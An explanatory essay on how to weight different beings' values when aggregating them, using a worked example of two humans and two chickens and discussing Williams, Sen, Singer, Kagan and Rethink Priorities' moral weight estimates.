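# Whose values should count, and how much: can any moral weighting be neutral?

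## What is being combined, and where weights enter

Cosmopolitan aggregation means combining the values of many beings into one basis for decision, including beings who could not have forced others to include them. The subject belongs partly to ethics and partly to social choice theory, the branch of economics and philosophy that studies how to turn many people's preferences into a single choice. Anyone who holds power over others and wants to use it on everyone's behalf faces this problem, whether a legislature or a parent dividing a meal. Philosophers often prefer the extreme case of an agent that controls everything, because it removes the usual limits on what the agent could do for others.

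Such an agent has to decide who "everyone" is, and how much say each of them gets. A being's moral weight is how much its interests or wishes count compared with another's. People who sincerely agree that they should act on everyone's values still disagree about moral weights. The same wishes can lead to very different worlds depending on which weights the agent applies.

### Giving a share and trading for one

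Some agents appear to be aggregating values when they are only insuring themselves against losing. Take two rivals who each have an even chance of winning control of all resources, and who each care only about their own projects. Suppose that extra resources matter less to a rival the more it already has, so that a share *s* of the world is worth √s to it. If they leave the matter to chance, each can expect ½ × √1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. If they make a binding promise that the winner will hand over half, each gets √0.5, or about 0.71, whoever wins. An observer who saw only the aftermath would see a winner giving away half the world, but the winner agreed to this in exchange for half the world if it lost, which it valued more.

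Suppose there is also a third being that never had any chance of winning. It has nothing to trade, because there is no outcome in which it would have anything to give, so the two rivals will leave it with nothing, however few resources its wishes would take. A cosmopolitan agent gives it a share anyway. To do so, the agent gives up resources for things it will never see, and for some things it dislikes, because somebody else wants them.

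A reader's comment on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes weak creatures discussing the approach of humans who could easily destroy them. One creature hopes that the humans care a tiny bit about being nice and will leave the creatures a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another expects the humans to have strong opinions about how the creatures' society should look, and to impose a transformation about as bad, by the creatures' own standards, as murder. Neither is counting on a trade with the humans. The second creature's worry also shows that a benefactor can give a being a great deal of attention and still leave it no say over its own life, which is why much of the discussion concerns control as well as kindness. A being's share of control is the fraction of total resources or influence that it may direct as it wishes.

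### Utility, and four places for a weight

Utility is a number that represents how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. The standard construction, by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, derives the numbers from choices between gambles. It assigns 0 to a person's worst outcome and 1 to the best. If the person is indifferent between a middling outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7. If the person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, the person will always prefer the gamble with the higher average utility, weighted by probability. But the choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, since multiplying every number by ten, or adding five to each, leaves the predicted choices the same. The numbers therefore carry no information about how one person's preferences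 compare with another's. The essay *On interpersonal utility theory* (1971) points out that utility is a technical concept that has its meaning inside a theory, and that nothing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of personal preference depends on comparing people.

Comparison becomes unavoidable once somebody wants to combine utilities. The most familiar method is a weighted sum:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

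Here uᵢ is the utility of person *i* and wᵢ is that person's weight. A judgement about who matters more can enter most obviously through the wᵢ, but it can also enter in three other places.

One place where weights enter is the list of beings from 1 to *n*, because a being that is not on the list counts for zero. The list might contain everything that reproduces itself, which is comparatively easy to define. It would then include every cell in a human body as well as the human, and it is hard to know what giving all of them an equal say would mean. Or it might contain everything that suffers when it gets no say. That probably leaves out bacteria, but it requires a definition of suffering. In some schemes the members on the list also decide how much everyone else counts, so a being left off loses its say in that decision as well as its own share.

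Once the list is set, the weights decide how much each member counts. Moral standing may well be a matter of degree, and it is not obvious what the degrees would depend on. Intelligence and the capacity to suffer are both candidates, and they can rank the same two animals very differently.

The scale of each uᵢ also affects how much each person counts, though less visibly than the weights do. Suppose Alice wants red walls and Bob wants blue ones, and each gives a utility of 1 to the preferred colour and 0 to the other. With equal weights, the result is a tie. If Bob's numbers are multiplied by three, blue wins, even though nothing about Bob has changed. Tripling someone's utilities has the same effect on the sum as tripling that person's weight, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until somebody fixes the units. Economists and philosophers call this step normalisation, which means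 rescaling different people's utilities so that they can be added.

The economist William Stanley Jevons doubted in 1871 that anyone could find the right units. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) opens with the passage, in which he wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another. Nobody would ever discover the difference if it held in the same ratio in all directions, he argued, because each person weighs motives only against other motives in the same mind. In 1932 Lionel Robbins used this point against a popular argument for redistribution, which assumed that extra money satisfies the rich less than the poor. According to Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, Robbins accepted that people compare each other's satisfaction all the time. But he took the variation in these comparisons across times and places as evidence that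 they were conventional, and he held that no test could show whose satisfaction was greater.

That is a serious objection to treating the comparison as a scientific finding, but it gives less help to someone who has to decide. Philip Wicksteed shared Jevons's doubts about the science, yet he described a mother dividing cream among her children and judging which want was more important. Levy and Peart use the example to argue that people do by common sense what economists cannot do by science. Anyone who adds utilities has to make the comparison, because the units of the numbers they add already imply one.

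The remaining place where weights can enter is the default outcome. Francis Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881) has a diagram of Robinson Crusoe and Friday bargaining over labour and wages. Its zero point is no labour and no wages, the isolation both men return to if they fail to agree, and neither has reason to accept terms worse than that. What each party gets if bargaining fails is now called the disagreement point, and moving it can have the same effect as changing a weight. Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 units to divide, and they split equally whatever the agreement adds to what they would have had without it. If both would otherwise have nothing, they get 50 each. If Alice would otherwise have 40 and Bob nothing, the agreement adds 60, so the same rule gives Alice 70 and Bob 30, even though it contains no weight in her favour.

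### What an agent would permit and what it would buy

When dividing control, it helps to distinguish two attitudes that people usually both call "caring." An agent's caring distribution is its view of how much control each being ought to have. Its utility distribution is what it would do with its own share of control, including any gifts to others.

Something can appear in one distribution and not the other. A collector might happily spend resources on keeping a crystal, which puts it in the collector's utility distribution, without thinking that a crystal should have a say in anything. The same collector might give an irritating neighbour nothing, yet believe that the neighbour, as a thinking creature, ought to have a share. Someone who finds octopuses disgusting may likewise hold that they deserve control in proportion to their intelligence. A close friend will usually appear in both distributions,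 getting one share as a person and a further gift as a friend.

Edgeworth had already put concern for others into a formula. A sympathetic bargainer, he suggested, maximises their own utility plus λ times the other party's, where λ is a "coefficient of effective sympathy". At λ = 0 the bargainer is the purely self-interested agent of economic theory, and at λ = 1 the other party's pleasure counts the same as their own. As sympathy grows, the range of bargains the two might strike narrows towards the one a utilitarian would choose. But λ describes what the bargainer wants, so it belongs wholly to the utility distribution. A person whose λ for a neighbour is zero can still think the neighbour entitled to control.

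The two distributions combine in a simple way. Let cᵢ be the share of control that the caring distribution gives to member *i*, with all the shares adding up to 1. Let gᵢⱼ be the fraction of that share which member *i* then spends on recipient *j*, where *j* may be the member itself, another member or an object. The final share of resources going to *j* is

fⱼ = c₁g₁ⱼ + c₂g₂ⱼ + … + cₙgₙⱼ

If the agent in charge gives all control to itself, its own *c* is 1 and everyone else's is 0. The outcome is then its own utility distribution. Others may still do well if the agent likes them.

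### Two humans and two chickens

A world with four members, two humans and two chickens, illustrates the method. The humans, Alice and Bob, love each other and want the same things. Each would spend 40% of any share on their own existence, 40% on the other's, 10% on their house and 10% on the two chickens that live around it (5% per chicken). Each chicken is a self-only member, meaning that it keeps its whole share and gives no weight to anyone else, whether because it cannot or will not. Real chickens may have wider concerns, but this assumption keeps the arithmetic short. The house is not a member and receives resources only because the humans like it.

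Alice and Bob differ only in their caring distributions. Alice ranks creatures by something like intelligence and counts one human as much as ten chickens. Bob uses the ability to suffer and counts humans and chickens equally. One of them comes to control everything and divides it up in good faith.

Suppose first that it is Alice. Two humans at ten units each and two chickens at one unit each make 22 units, so each human gets 10/22 of all control and each chicken gets 1/22. Alice and Bob then each give the other 40% of their share, and these gifts cancel because the shares are equal. Each human also gives a tenth of their share to the house and a tenth to the chickens, which leaves each human with 8/22, or 4/11. The house receives 2/22 in total, or 1/11. The chickens split the same amount equally, so each goes from 1/22 to 2/22, or 1/11.

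If Bob is in control, each of the four gets 1/4, or 10/40. The humans' gifts to each other cancel again, and each human keeps 80% of 10/40, or 8/40. The house gets 1/40 from each human and ends with 2/40. The chickens split another 2/40, so each ends with 11/40.

| Recipient | Control at the start, Alice's weights | Final share, Alice's weights | Control at the start, Bob's weights | Final share, Bob's weights |
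|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each human | 10/22 | 4/11 (36.4%) | 10/40 | 8/40 (20%) |
| The house | 0 | 1/11 (9.1%) | 0 | 2/40 (5%) |
| Each chicken | 1/22 | 1/11 (9.1%) | 10/40 | 11/40 (27.5%) |

Under equal weights the chickens finish ahead of the humans, although neither human wanted that result when deciding how to spend a share. Each human starts with 10/40, gives 1/40 to the house and 1/40 to the chickens, receives nothing, and finishes with 8/40. Each chicken also starts with 10/40 but finishes with 11/40, because any member that gives nothing and receives something ends above its starting share. Two-thirds of the 3/40 gap comes from what the humans give away. If they kept the 1/40 they give to the chickens, each human would have 9/40 and each chicken 10/40, so the chickens would still be ahead.

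A fairly modest change in the weights can reverse the order. If a human counts as *k* chickens, each human finishes with 0.8k and each chicken with 1 + 0.1k, in units of one chicken's weight. These are equal when k = 10/7, or about 1.43. Below that value, the chickens finish ahead, even for someone who believes that humans matter more.

The calculation also assumes that Bob keeps what Alice gives him. There is a good case for letting him pass it on, since caring about someone normally includes caring about what they care about, and a gift that the recipient cannot redirect is hardly control. Suppose the humans divide every gift from each other in the same proportions as before. In each round they keep 40% of what they hold, give 20% to the house and the chickens, and pass 40% on to be divided again. In the end two-thirds of the humans' control stays with them, a sixth goes to the house and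 a sixth to the chickens. Under Bob's weights each human now finishes with 1/6 (16.7%), the house with 1/12 and each chicken with 7/24 (29.2%). The gap widens because in each extra round the humans can give more control to recipients that give none back.

How bad this is depends on whether one counts control or resources. Each human controlled a quarter of the world, including the part they chose to give away, so Bob's weights produced the equality of control he intended. But the weights also devoted more resources to a chicken's existence than to a human's, which Alice would find horrifying.

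Alice would even prefer a Bob who made no attempt to act for everyone. If Bob spent the whole world's resources according to his own utility distribution, each human would get 40%, the house 10% and each chicken 5%. About 8% of all resources would have to be reallocated to turn that division into the one under Alice's weights, compared with about 37% to turn the division under Bob's weights into hers. Although Alice and Bob share an aim and have identical tastes, the outcome under her weights is much closer to plain self-interest than to the outcome under his. Each therefore has reason to want to choose the weights, since the chooser gets the division he or she thinks right.

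The example settles the other three entry points by stipulation. The list includes the chickens but not the house. The agent divides control instead of adding up satisfaction, so it does not need to normalise utilities, although a quarter of the world might satisfy a chicken far more completely than it would satisfy a human. The members do not bargain, because they have no fallback, and the chickens could not refuse the terms even if they had one.

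Bob's rule hands every member the same quarter and leaves them with unequal results, so whether it is neutral depends on the sense of the word. The political theorist Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), calls a state neutral in its treatment when its institutions and policies are equally accommodating of rival conceptions of the good, that is, of rival views about what makes a life go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* use "neutrality of effect" for the demand that the consequences of state action be neutral between such conceptions. Patten presents equal accommodation as a third conception, distinct both from neutrality of effects and from neutrality of intentions, which concerns the aims behind a policy. For weightings it is convenient to use "neutrality of treatment" more broadly than Patten does, so that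 it also covers a rule whose justification is neutral:

- Neutrality of treatment: the rule or its justification favours no one's values, though its results may suit some better than others.
- Neutrality of effect: the results leave no one's values better or worse served than anyone else's.

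## The view that every weighting favours someone

Some people who share the cosmopolitan aim conclude that no weighting can be neutral, however fairly the agent who chose it meant to act. Their argument turns on the position of whoever does the choosing:

1. Well-meaning agents have different caring distributions, but only one set of weights can take effect.
2. An agent who disagrees with those weights thinks that some beings have too much control or too little.
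3. Once the weights are in force, the agent can change this only with its own share, by giving to beings it thinks have too little and withholding gifts from beings it thinks have too much.
4. Whatever the agent spends on correction, it cannot spend according to its own utility distribution.
5. The agent who chose the weights agrees with them and has nothing to correct.
6. The chooser therefore has more effective control than a dissenter with an equal share, because it can spend more of that share on what it wants.

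The chooser need not end up with a larger share. Bob's weights give him a quarter of all control, whereas Alice's would have given him 10/22. Anyone who agrees with the chooser also gets the advantage. A dissenter can refuse to give up anything to correct the division, but must then live with one that seems unjust, which the chooser never has to do. A sincere cosmopolitan who chose the weights would not want this privilege but would still have it.

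### What correction costs

The world of two humans and two chickens shows how large the loss can be. The figures below are calculated from that example and do not come from a published source.

Suppose Alice's weights are in force and Bob wants each chicken to finish with the 11/40 that his own weights would have produced. Together the chickens need 121/220 of the world. They start with 20/220, and Alice's usual gift of a tenth of her share adds 10/220. Bob has to supply the other 91/220 from his share of 100/220, so he must give the chickens 91% of what he has, compared with the 10% he would give if he agreed with the weights.

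Bob can get exactly the division he wants in this way if he divides the remaining 9% in his usual proportions, with 4% for himself, 4% for Alice and 1% for the house. But he does as well as if he had chosen only because Alice loves him and spends 40% of her own share on his existence, so the case is a weaker objection to the argument than it seems. Suppose instead that each human kept the 40% that now goes to the other. The uncorrected division would be the same as before, since the gifts cancelled out, but after giving away 91%, Bob would have 3.6% of the world for himself and Alice would have 36.4%. The whole correction would have come out of his share, including the half that he thinks Alice owed.

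If Alice disapproved of Bob's generosity, she could also stop giving the chickens anything. Each chicken would then have 27.3% even if Bob gave away everything he had, which is less than the 27.5% he wants them to have.

When Bob's weights are in force, Alice can hardly correct them. She thinks each chicken should finish with 1/11 of the world, or 9.1%. Each starts with a quarter, and Bob's usual gift adds another 1/80. If Alice gives the chickens nothing, each still holds 21/80, or 26.3%, compared with 27.5% if she gives as usual. If Bob were free to pass on what she gives him, she could reduce their share slightly further by giving him less, because he would pass some of her gift to the chickens. But it would be odd for a cosmopolitan to penalise someone she loves for his opinion about chickens.

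The example shows that people can offset bad weights with their own gifts in only one direction, so the weights still matter. A gift can raise a member's share above what the weights provide but cannot reduce that share. Dissenters with enough control of their own can help a being that the weights undercount, but they can do almost nothing about one that the weights overcount. A chooser who was unsure of the weights might therefore favour members who would pass control on over those who would keep it. But an undercounted being would then depend on other members' continued generosity for something that it might have had by right.

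### Voting on the weights

If choosing the weights is a privilege, the obvious remedy is to let everyone choose them together, but the result still depends on who votes and how many votes they have. For example, each voter could propose a division of control, and the agent in charge could take the average. Alice and Bob would each propose the division that follows from their own weights, and each chicken, which gives weight only to itself, would propose that it have all the control.

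| Voters | Control for each human | Control for each chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob, one vote each | 31/88 (35.2%) | 13/88 (14.8%) |
| All four, one vote each | 31/176 (17.6%) | 57/176 (32.4%) |
| All four, ten votes per human and one per chicken | 155/484 (32.0%) | 87/484 (18.0%) |

The first electorate weights humans equally and gives chickens no weight, though it looks even-handed to the two humans. Bob would prefer the second electorate, and Alice would prefer the third to the second. If they held another vote to choose among the electorates, they would first have to decide who could vote and how much each vote counted, and any vote to settle that would raise the same question.

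The philosopher Bernard Gert defines impartiality in relation to a particular group and a particular respect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) explains, an agent is impartial in this sense if their actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group they benefit or harm. A professor can be impartial between her own children in the care she gives them while preferring them to other people's children. Similarly, a vote can be impartial between Alice and Bob without being impartial between Alice and a chicken. Calling a vote impartial is therefore uninformative until someone specifies the group, and specifying the group is part of choosing the weights.

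Even with the regress, the choice of electorate matters less than the original choice of weights. If Alice and Bob compete to impose their weights directly, each chicken's control is either 4.5% or 25%, a gap of about 20 percentage points. If they compete to impose their weights on the voters, it is either 18.0% or 32.4%, a gap of about 14 points. However, applying Bob's weights to the voters gives the chickens more control than he thinks they should have, because he gave equal votes to two members who vote only for themselves.

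### If weights are preferences

A correct weighting that held whether or not anyone voted for it would stop the regress. Anti-realists about moral weights think there is none. They deny that there is any ordering of creatures, whether by intelligence or by the capacity to suffer, that every clear-thinking agent would have to accept. On their view, how much a person wants chickens to count is one of that person's preferences, even though it is a preference about who should have a say.

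Someone might be certain that they would let three dogs die to save a human, yet doubt that this decision reflects any true ratio of dogs to humans. Suppose they meet a far more powerful agent who is just as sincere but would let three humans die to save a dog. On the anti-realist reading, the person cannot show that the other agent is wrong about what the creatures are worth, but has every reason to try to stop it. Two agents who both want to act for everyone can therefore be opponents. Either good agents can be enemies, or calling an agent "good" means only that its preferences are close enough to the speaker's.

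Opponents like these can compromise instead of fighting. Bob would rather each chicken control 14.8% of the world than 4.5%, and Alice would rather each control 14.8% than 25%. If each might lose a contest over the weights, both may prefer the average of 14.8%. They would accept it as a compromise, without either having found that the other was right.

Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* is one of the best-known defences of the idea that judgements about which beings matter are made from a particular point of view. Williams argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which human beings are either important or unimportant. Human beings matter more to us, the human beings having the discussion. Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer regard this preference as a prejudice like racism, and hold that the seriousness of killing a creature depends on characteristics such as self-awareness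 and rationality. Williams asks why those characteristics should count when being human does not. If they count because we value them, he replies, we also value being human. If they are supposed to be better in themselves, the critic is relying on the cosmic point of view that Williams rejects.

Both Alice and Bob face this challenge, because no outside standard makes either intelligence or the capacity to suffer the proper basis for a weight. Williams's own preference for humans faces it too. An outline headed *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* points out that someone who denies that humans matter more is also judging from the human point of view, and needs a cosmic one no more than Williams does. His argument applies equally to both positions, so it alone gives no reason to prefer Alice's weights to Bob's.

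Utilitarians sometimes answer Williams by imagining an ideal observer who knows everything and has no favourites. He replies that anyone who really took on all the suffering in the world would find it unendurable and would want to destroy the planet. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that this holds only for an observer who ignores happiness. In *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), the philosopher Christopher Grau defends Williams by arguing that a sane person who felt that much suffering would get little comfort from also feeling the world's pleasures. Even if Grau is right about what a person could bear, one can compare sufferings without feeling all of them.

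The more serious difficulty with using an ideal observer to set weights is the circularity that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. A merely detached observer may lack the compassion and practical wisdom that good judgement needs. But an observer defined as wise enough to guarantee the right answer is ideal by definition, and cannot help anyone who does not already know that answer. To decide between Alice and Bob, the observer would have to know how much a chicken should count.

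Williams ends with a story about benevolent aliens who have more experience than humans of running peaceful societies. They find that human attachments cause instability and propose to remove these attachments painlessly, along with some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams asks "Which side are you on?" of people who appeal only to principles they share with the aliens. He thinks these people might have to agree to the proposal, perhaps even if the aliens decided to remove humanity altogether.

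The aliens mean well, but the weights they choose leave everyone else far worse off. That outcome depends on how they choose to be benevolent. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* points out that trying to respect someone's preferences often involves respecting their autonomy and self-determination. Aliens who respected humans in that way could disagree with them about a great deal and still leave most of human life alone.

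### Partial views that can improve

Williams treats the lack of an outside standpoint as a reason to stop apologising for a partial one. Other philosophers accept that people always judge from somewhere, but leave more room for some judgements to be less partial than others. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought it self-evident that one individual's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view of the Universe". The philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts this, but asks whether that point of view should dominate practical reasoning when each of us also has a life to live. According to *Going Nowhere* (2009), Nagel affirms in *The View from Nowhere* that some truths about values do not depend on how values appear to us. In the same book he treats objectivity as a matter of degree, with a view becoming more objective as it relies less on its holder's particular position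 and make-up.

In *Objectivity and Position*, the economist Amartya Sen (1992) agrees that in one obvious sense there can be no view from nowhere, because every observation comes from some position. But he denies that this makes every observation merely subjective. The moon looks small from the earth, and anyone there can confirm it. Sen calls such a claim positionally objective. People construct what he calls a trans-positional view by comparing what can be seen from different positions and combining it discerningly.

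Sen's figures from India show how such a comparison can expose a bias. When he wrote, life expectancy was more than 70 years in Kerala, compared with an Indian average of 57, yet people in Kerala reported by far the most illness. People in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh reported very little illness and died at extremely high rates. Sen argues that education and access to doctors make people both healthier and more aware of their illnesses. An official who weighted people's claims to treatment by how ill they said they were would therefore favour Kerala over Bihar. The official might have no favourites and the people of Bihar might not complain, but both could see the mistake from death records.

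A weighting can be wrong regardless of whose values one starts from. Baujard and Gilardone (2016) read Sen as relying on public reasoning to correct such errors. On their reading, it gives people in each position more information, so a person's view can become more trans-positional, or less tied to one position, while remaining their own. If Bob's weights rest partly on a false belief about what chickens can feel, he may change them when he learns more, without anyone outvoting him.

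This helps to the extent that the disagreement is factual. Alice and Bob might agree on all the facts about chickens and still differ over whether intelligence or the capacity to suffer should decide how much control each being gets. Sen accepts that an appropriate trans-positional view may not exist. He also compares combining positions to the problems of social choice theory, which means that somebody has to choose a rule for combining them. The regress then returns for any disagreement that the evidence doesn't settle.

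### Reducing the advantage

Even if every weighting favours someone, some weightings favour their chooser much more than others do. Suppose Alice simply took all control for herself. By Bob's caring distribution, 75% of it would be in the wrong hands, and by her own caring distribution 55% would be. If either of them imposed their weights on the other, the dissenter would think that 41% was in the wrong hands. If they used the average of their two proposals, each would think that about 20% was. The average is still not neutral, since the chickens had no say in it, but neither human could reasonably call it as biased as outright seizure. (These figures measure control. Measured by final resources, a seizure by Bob would still suit Alice better than his weights, but only because he loves her.)

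Splitting the difference leaves Bob with more power than Alice to correct the remaining gap between the result and what each of them wants. Each chicken would finish with 18.3%. Bob could raise that to the 27.5% he wants by giving the chickens 62% of his share, whereas Alice could only lower it to 16.5% by withdrawing her usual gift. Because a gift can only raise the recipient's share, a compromise halfway between two views leaves more power with the person who wants someone else to have more.

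The chooser could try to compensate the losers. Alice might keep her weights but offer to contribute half of what Bob's correction requires. If each of them gave the chickens 50.5% of their share, each chicken would finish with 11/40. Bob's weights would have produced the same division, so Alice would have kept her own weights in name only. She could instead offer Bob a smaller transfer to use as he liked. This would make up for some of his loss, but he objected that the chickens had too little, and the transfer does not fix that unless he passes it on to them. If Bob were the chooser, he would have even less to offer Alice, because she objects to how much control the chickens have, and he cannot take it back after the weights take effect.

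Whoever chooses the weights may still have a particular reason to compensate the people who lose by them. Sen argues that people can rightly judge the same outcome differently because of their part in it: Macbeth and Lady Macbeth have reasons to see Duncan's death differently from the way others see it. By similar reasoning, someone who imposed the weights may have a responsibility to those who lose that a bystander with the same opinions does not have. That responsibility would not determine how much compensation is enough.

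A lottery might remove the privilege by making it impossible to know in advance who will choose. If Alice and Bob toss a coin, they have the same chance of imposing their weights, so the procedure favours neither of them. The result still favours the winner, since the loser has to live with the winner's weights and pay for any corrections. A lottery also doesn't make the choice a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes a parent who promises an heirloom to one son, Phil, then tosses a coin to decide whether he or his brother Bill will inherit it. By tossing the coin, the parent is impartial between the sons but ignores Phil's claim. Similarly, if the chickens have a claim to more than Alice would give them, they still have that claim after she wins the toss.

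Alice and Bob also know their own values before the coin lands. John Rawls's contract theory goes further and has people negotiate without knowing their own particular advantages and disadvantages. Whoever sets up such a negotiation, or a lottery, has to decide which beings it covers. A coin toss between the humans gives each chicken 14.8% of control on average, the same as the vote in which only the humans took part. If all four members have an equal chance of choosing, each chicken's average rises to 32.4%, the same as when all four had one vote. Someone has to set each member's chance in the lottery, just as someone has to set its number of votes, and the two have the same effect on average control.

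## The view that there is a correct weighting

Votes and lotteries share out the choice of weights, but realists about moral weights think that an agent's weights can also be right or wrong, whoever chose them. If facts settle how much a chicken matters compared with a human, then a correct weighting is no more partisan than a correct map. If a map correctly shows the only well for miles on Alice's land, that suits Alice better than Bob, but the surveyor has not taken her side.

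A realist can accept most of the argument that every weighting favours someone. If Bob's weights are correct and he imposes them, he still has more effective control than Alice. But on this view, her disadvantage comes from her own mistake. Similarly, someone who misremembers where a bridge is will walk further than everyone else, but that is no reason to redraw the map. A correct weighting could therefore lack neutrality of effect but still have neutrality of treatment, since its justification appeals to no one's values in particular.

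The usual case for realism appeals to past errors. Many societies gave no weight to slaves, and most people now think those societies were wrong, not just that their preferences differed from ours. Anti-realists can explain part of the error without moral facts, because slaveholders often had false beliefs about what slaves could think and feel. The two sides disagree about a slaveholder who knew all the ordinary facts and still did not care. Realists think he was mistaken about something, while anti-realists can condemn him just as firmly but deny that he missed any further fact.

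Even if there is a correct weighting, somebody has to find it. Evolution gave people strong feelings for their own children and companions because those feelings helped their ancestors reproduce, which is no reason to expect the same feelings to be accurate about how much a chicken should count. Alice and Bob could both be realists and each be sure that the other is mistaken. To make progress, they would have to find out what a chicken can feel, which is plainly a scientific question, and decide whether feeling is what gives a being its weight, which is less clearly one.

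### Equal interests and graded status

The best-known candidate for the correct principle is Peter Singer's equal consideration of interests, which he defended in *Animal Liberation* (1975) and *Practical Ethics* (1979). It requires giving similar interests the same weight, whoever has them. A slap that makes a baby cry would hardly bother a horse, whose skin is much thicker, but a hard enough blow would hurt the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby. Singer holds that inflicting either pain without good reason would be equally wrong.

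Equal consideration does not require equal treatment, since a pig has no interest in learning to read. It also does not make all lives equally valuable, because a being with plans for the future may lose more by dying. The underlying idea, which philosophers call unitarianism, is that a given amount of welfare counts the same whoever has it. It implies that equally intense pains count equally in chickens and humans but, as Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* points out, not that chickens and humans feel the same in every situation.

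Shelly Kagan rejects unitarianism in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019). He argues that moral status comes in degrees and depends on psychological capacities, such as self-awareness and the ability to plan. The same amount of welfare counts for more in a being of higher status, so a person's toothache can matter more than an equally painful toothache in a mouse.

One of Kagan's arguments starts from the common belief that the worse off have a stronger claim to help. Even a healthy mouse has far less welfare than almost any human. If its welfare counted in the same way as a person's, mice would be among the worst-off members of society, and humans would owe them enormous transfers. Kagan finds this incredible and avoids it by adjusting each being's claim for its status. A unitarian can avoid it too, by denying that the worse off have a stronger claim, but many people would find that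 belief hard to give up.

Graded status has the awkward consequence that infants and some severely disabled people may rank below some animals, because they have fewer of the relevant capacities. Kagan suggests that a being's potential, and what it could have been, may also raise its status. This protects many of these humans, but it gives weight to capacities they do not have.

Bob resembles Singer in caring about suffering and ignoring intelligence, and Alice resembles Kagan. The resemblance is loose, because Alice and Bob divide control, whereas Singer and Kagan weigh interests. Suppose that each member's welfare rises with the square root of its resources, as it did for the two rivals who each hoped to win the world, and that a chicken gets a third as much welfare as a human from the same resources. An agent who counts all welfare equally and wants the largest total will shift resources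 towards the humans until an extra unit would add as much welfare for a chicken as for a human, which happens when each chicken has a ninth as much as each human. If the members make no gifts, each human gets 45% of the world and each chicken 5%.

Alice's weights gave each human 45.5% of control and each chicken 4.5%. An agent who follows Singer's principle could arrive at almost exactly this division, far from Bob's, which gives each chicken a quarter. An agent who also counted each unit of a chicken's welfare at a tenth of a human's, on grounds of status, would give each chicken only about 0.06%. The tenth is Alice's number, not Kagan's, and Kagan does not think morality is only about maximising a total. Alice's ratio of ten chickens to one human might reflect a difference in how much they can feel, a difference in status, or some of each.

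### How much a chicken can feel

The figure of one third is close to an estimate from the Moral Weight Project, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities worked on between May 2021 and October 2022. The project tried to estimate the welfare ranges of 11 farmed species. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare an individual can experience. According to Rethink Priorities' *Broadening our moral circles*, Singer said that in fifty years of writing about ethics and animals he had never seen a project so philosophically and empirically daring.

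The project assumed unitarianism and hedonism, the theory that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences. On these assumptions, a species' moral weight is how much welfare its members can have, which depends on how intense their pleasures and pains can be. Nobody can measure that intensity directly, so the researchers began with theories of what pleasure and pain are for. Such experiences might mark what is important, give an animal a common scale for comparing options, or help it learn. Each theory suggests traits that an animal with more intense experiences would be more likely to have.

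The researchers searched the scientific literature for more than 100 such traits. One was reversal learning, the ability to stop doing something that used to bring a reward and switch to something else. Others included parental care and a concept of oneself. For most traits, they recorded how likely each species was to have them, or marked the answer as unknown. They then combined the results in several models and ran simulations to see how widely the answers varied. They also partly adjusted for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than humans do. Finally, they reduced each estimate to allow for the chance that the species feels nothing.

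| Species | Median estimate | From the 5th to the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |

A human's range is 1 on this scale. The top of the interval for chickens is more than 400 times the bottom, and much of that spread comes from differences between models. For pigs, the lowest values come from a model that counts neurons. Without that model, the 5th percentile would be 0.20 instead of 0.005. The researchers found it implausible that bees scored higher than salmon, but left the scores unchanged because they saw no principled way to adjust them.

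The median for chickens compares the intensity of experiences at a given time, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. A comparison of whole lives must also account for their length. An animal that has half a human's range and lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the capacity for welfare of a human who lives for 80. Rethink Priorities expected people to use the ranges mostly for smaller comparisons. Suppose a chicken's range is a tenth of a human's, a caged hen is halfway to the worst life a chicken can have, and a cage-free hen is a quarter of the way there. If the good and bad halves of each range are the same size, moving one hen out of a cage for a year does as much good as 0.025 years of healthy human life, so moving forty hens equals one such year. With the median of 0.332, it would take only about twelve hens.

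Rethink Priorities called its numbers placeholders but was more confident of some broader claims. Assuming that hedonism is true and that the animals are sentient, it gave a 65% chance that humans and the vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of one another. The project became an Oxford University Press book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*. In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer said that the basic method had not changed, and he stood by the claim that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than human pain. In the book, the figure for chickens rose somewhat, to about 0.40, and the figure for shrimp rose by a larger factor.

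Critics have focused on the traits. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, objects that a species can score badly just because few people have studied it. The main model also records only whether a trait is present, so shrimp and bonobos both count as "social" though their social lives probably differ. And a list of 5,000 traits instead of a few dozen might favour more sophisticated animals, which probably have many more of the narrow traits that a longer list would include. Fischer agreed with all these limitations and called the models "toy models". He pointed out that the corrections would change the estimates in different directions, since better data would raise those for fish and flies while finer scoring would lower some of the others. He added that the project puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims a difference between species,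 and shrinks differences that it cannot justify.

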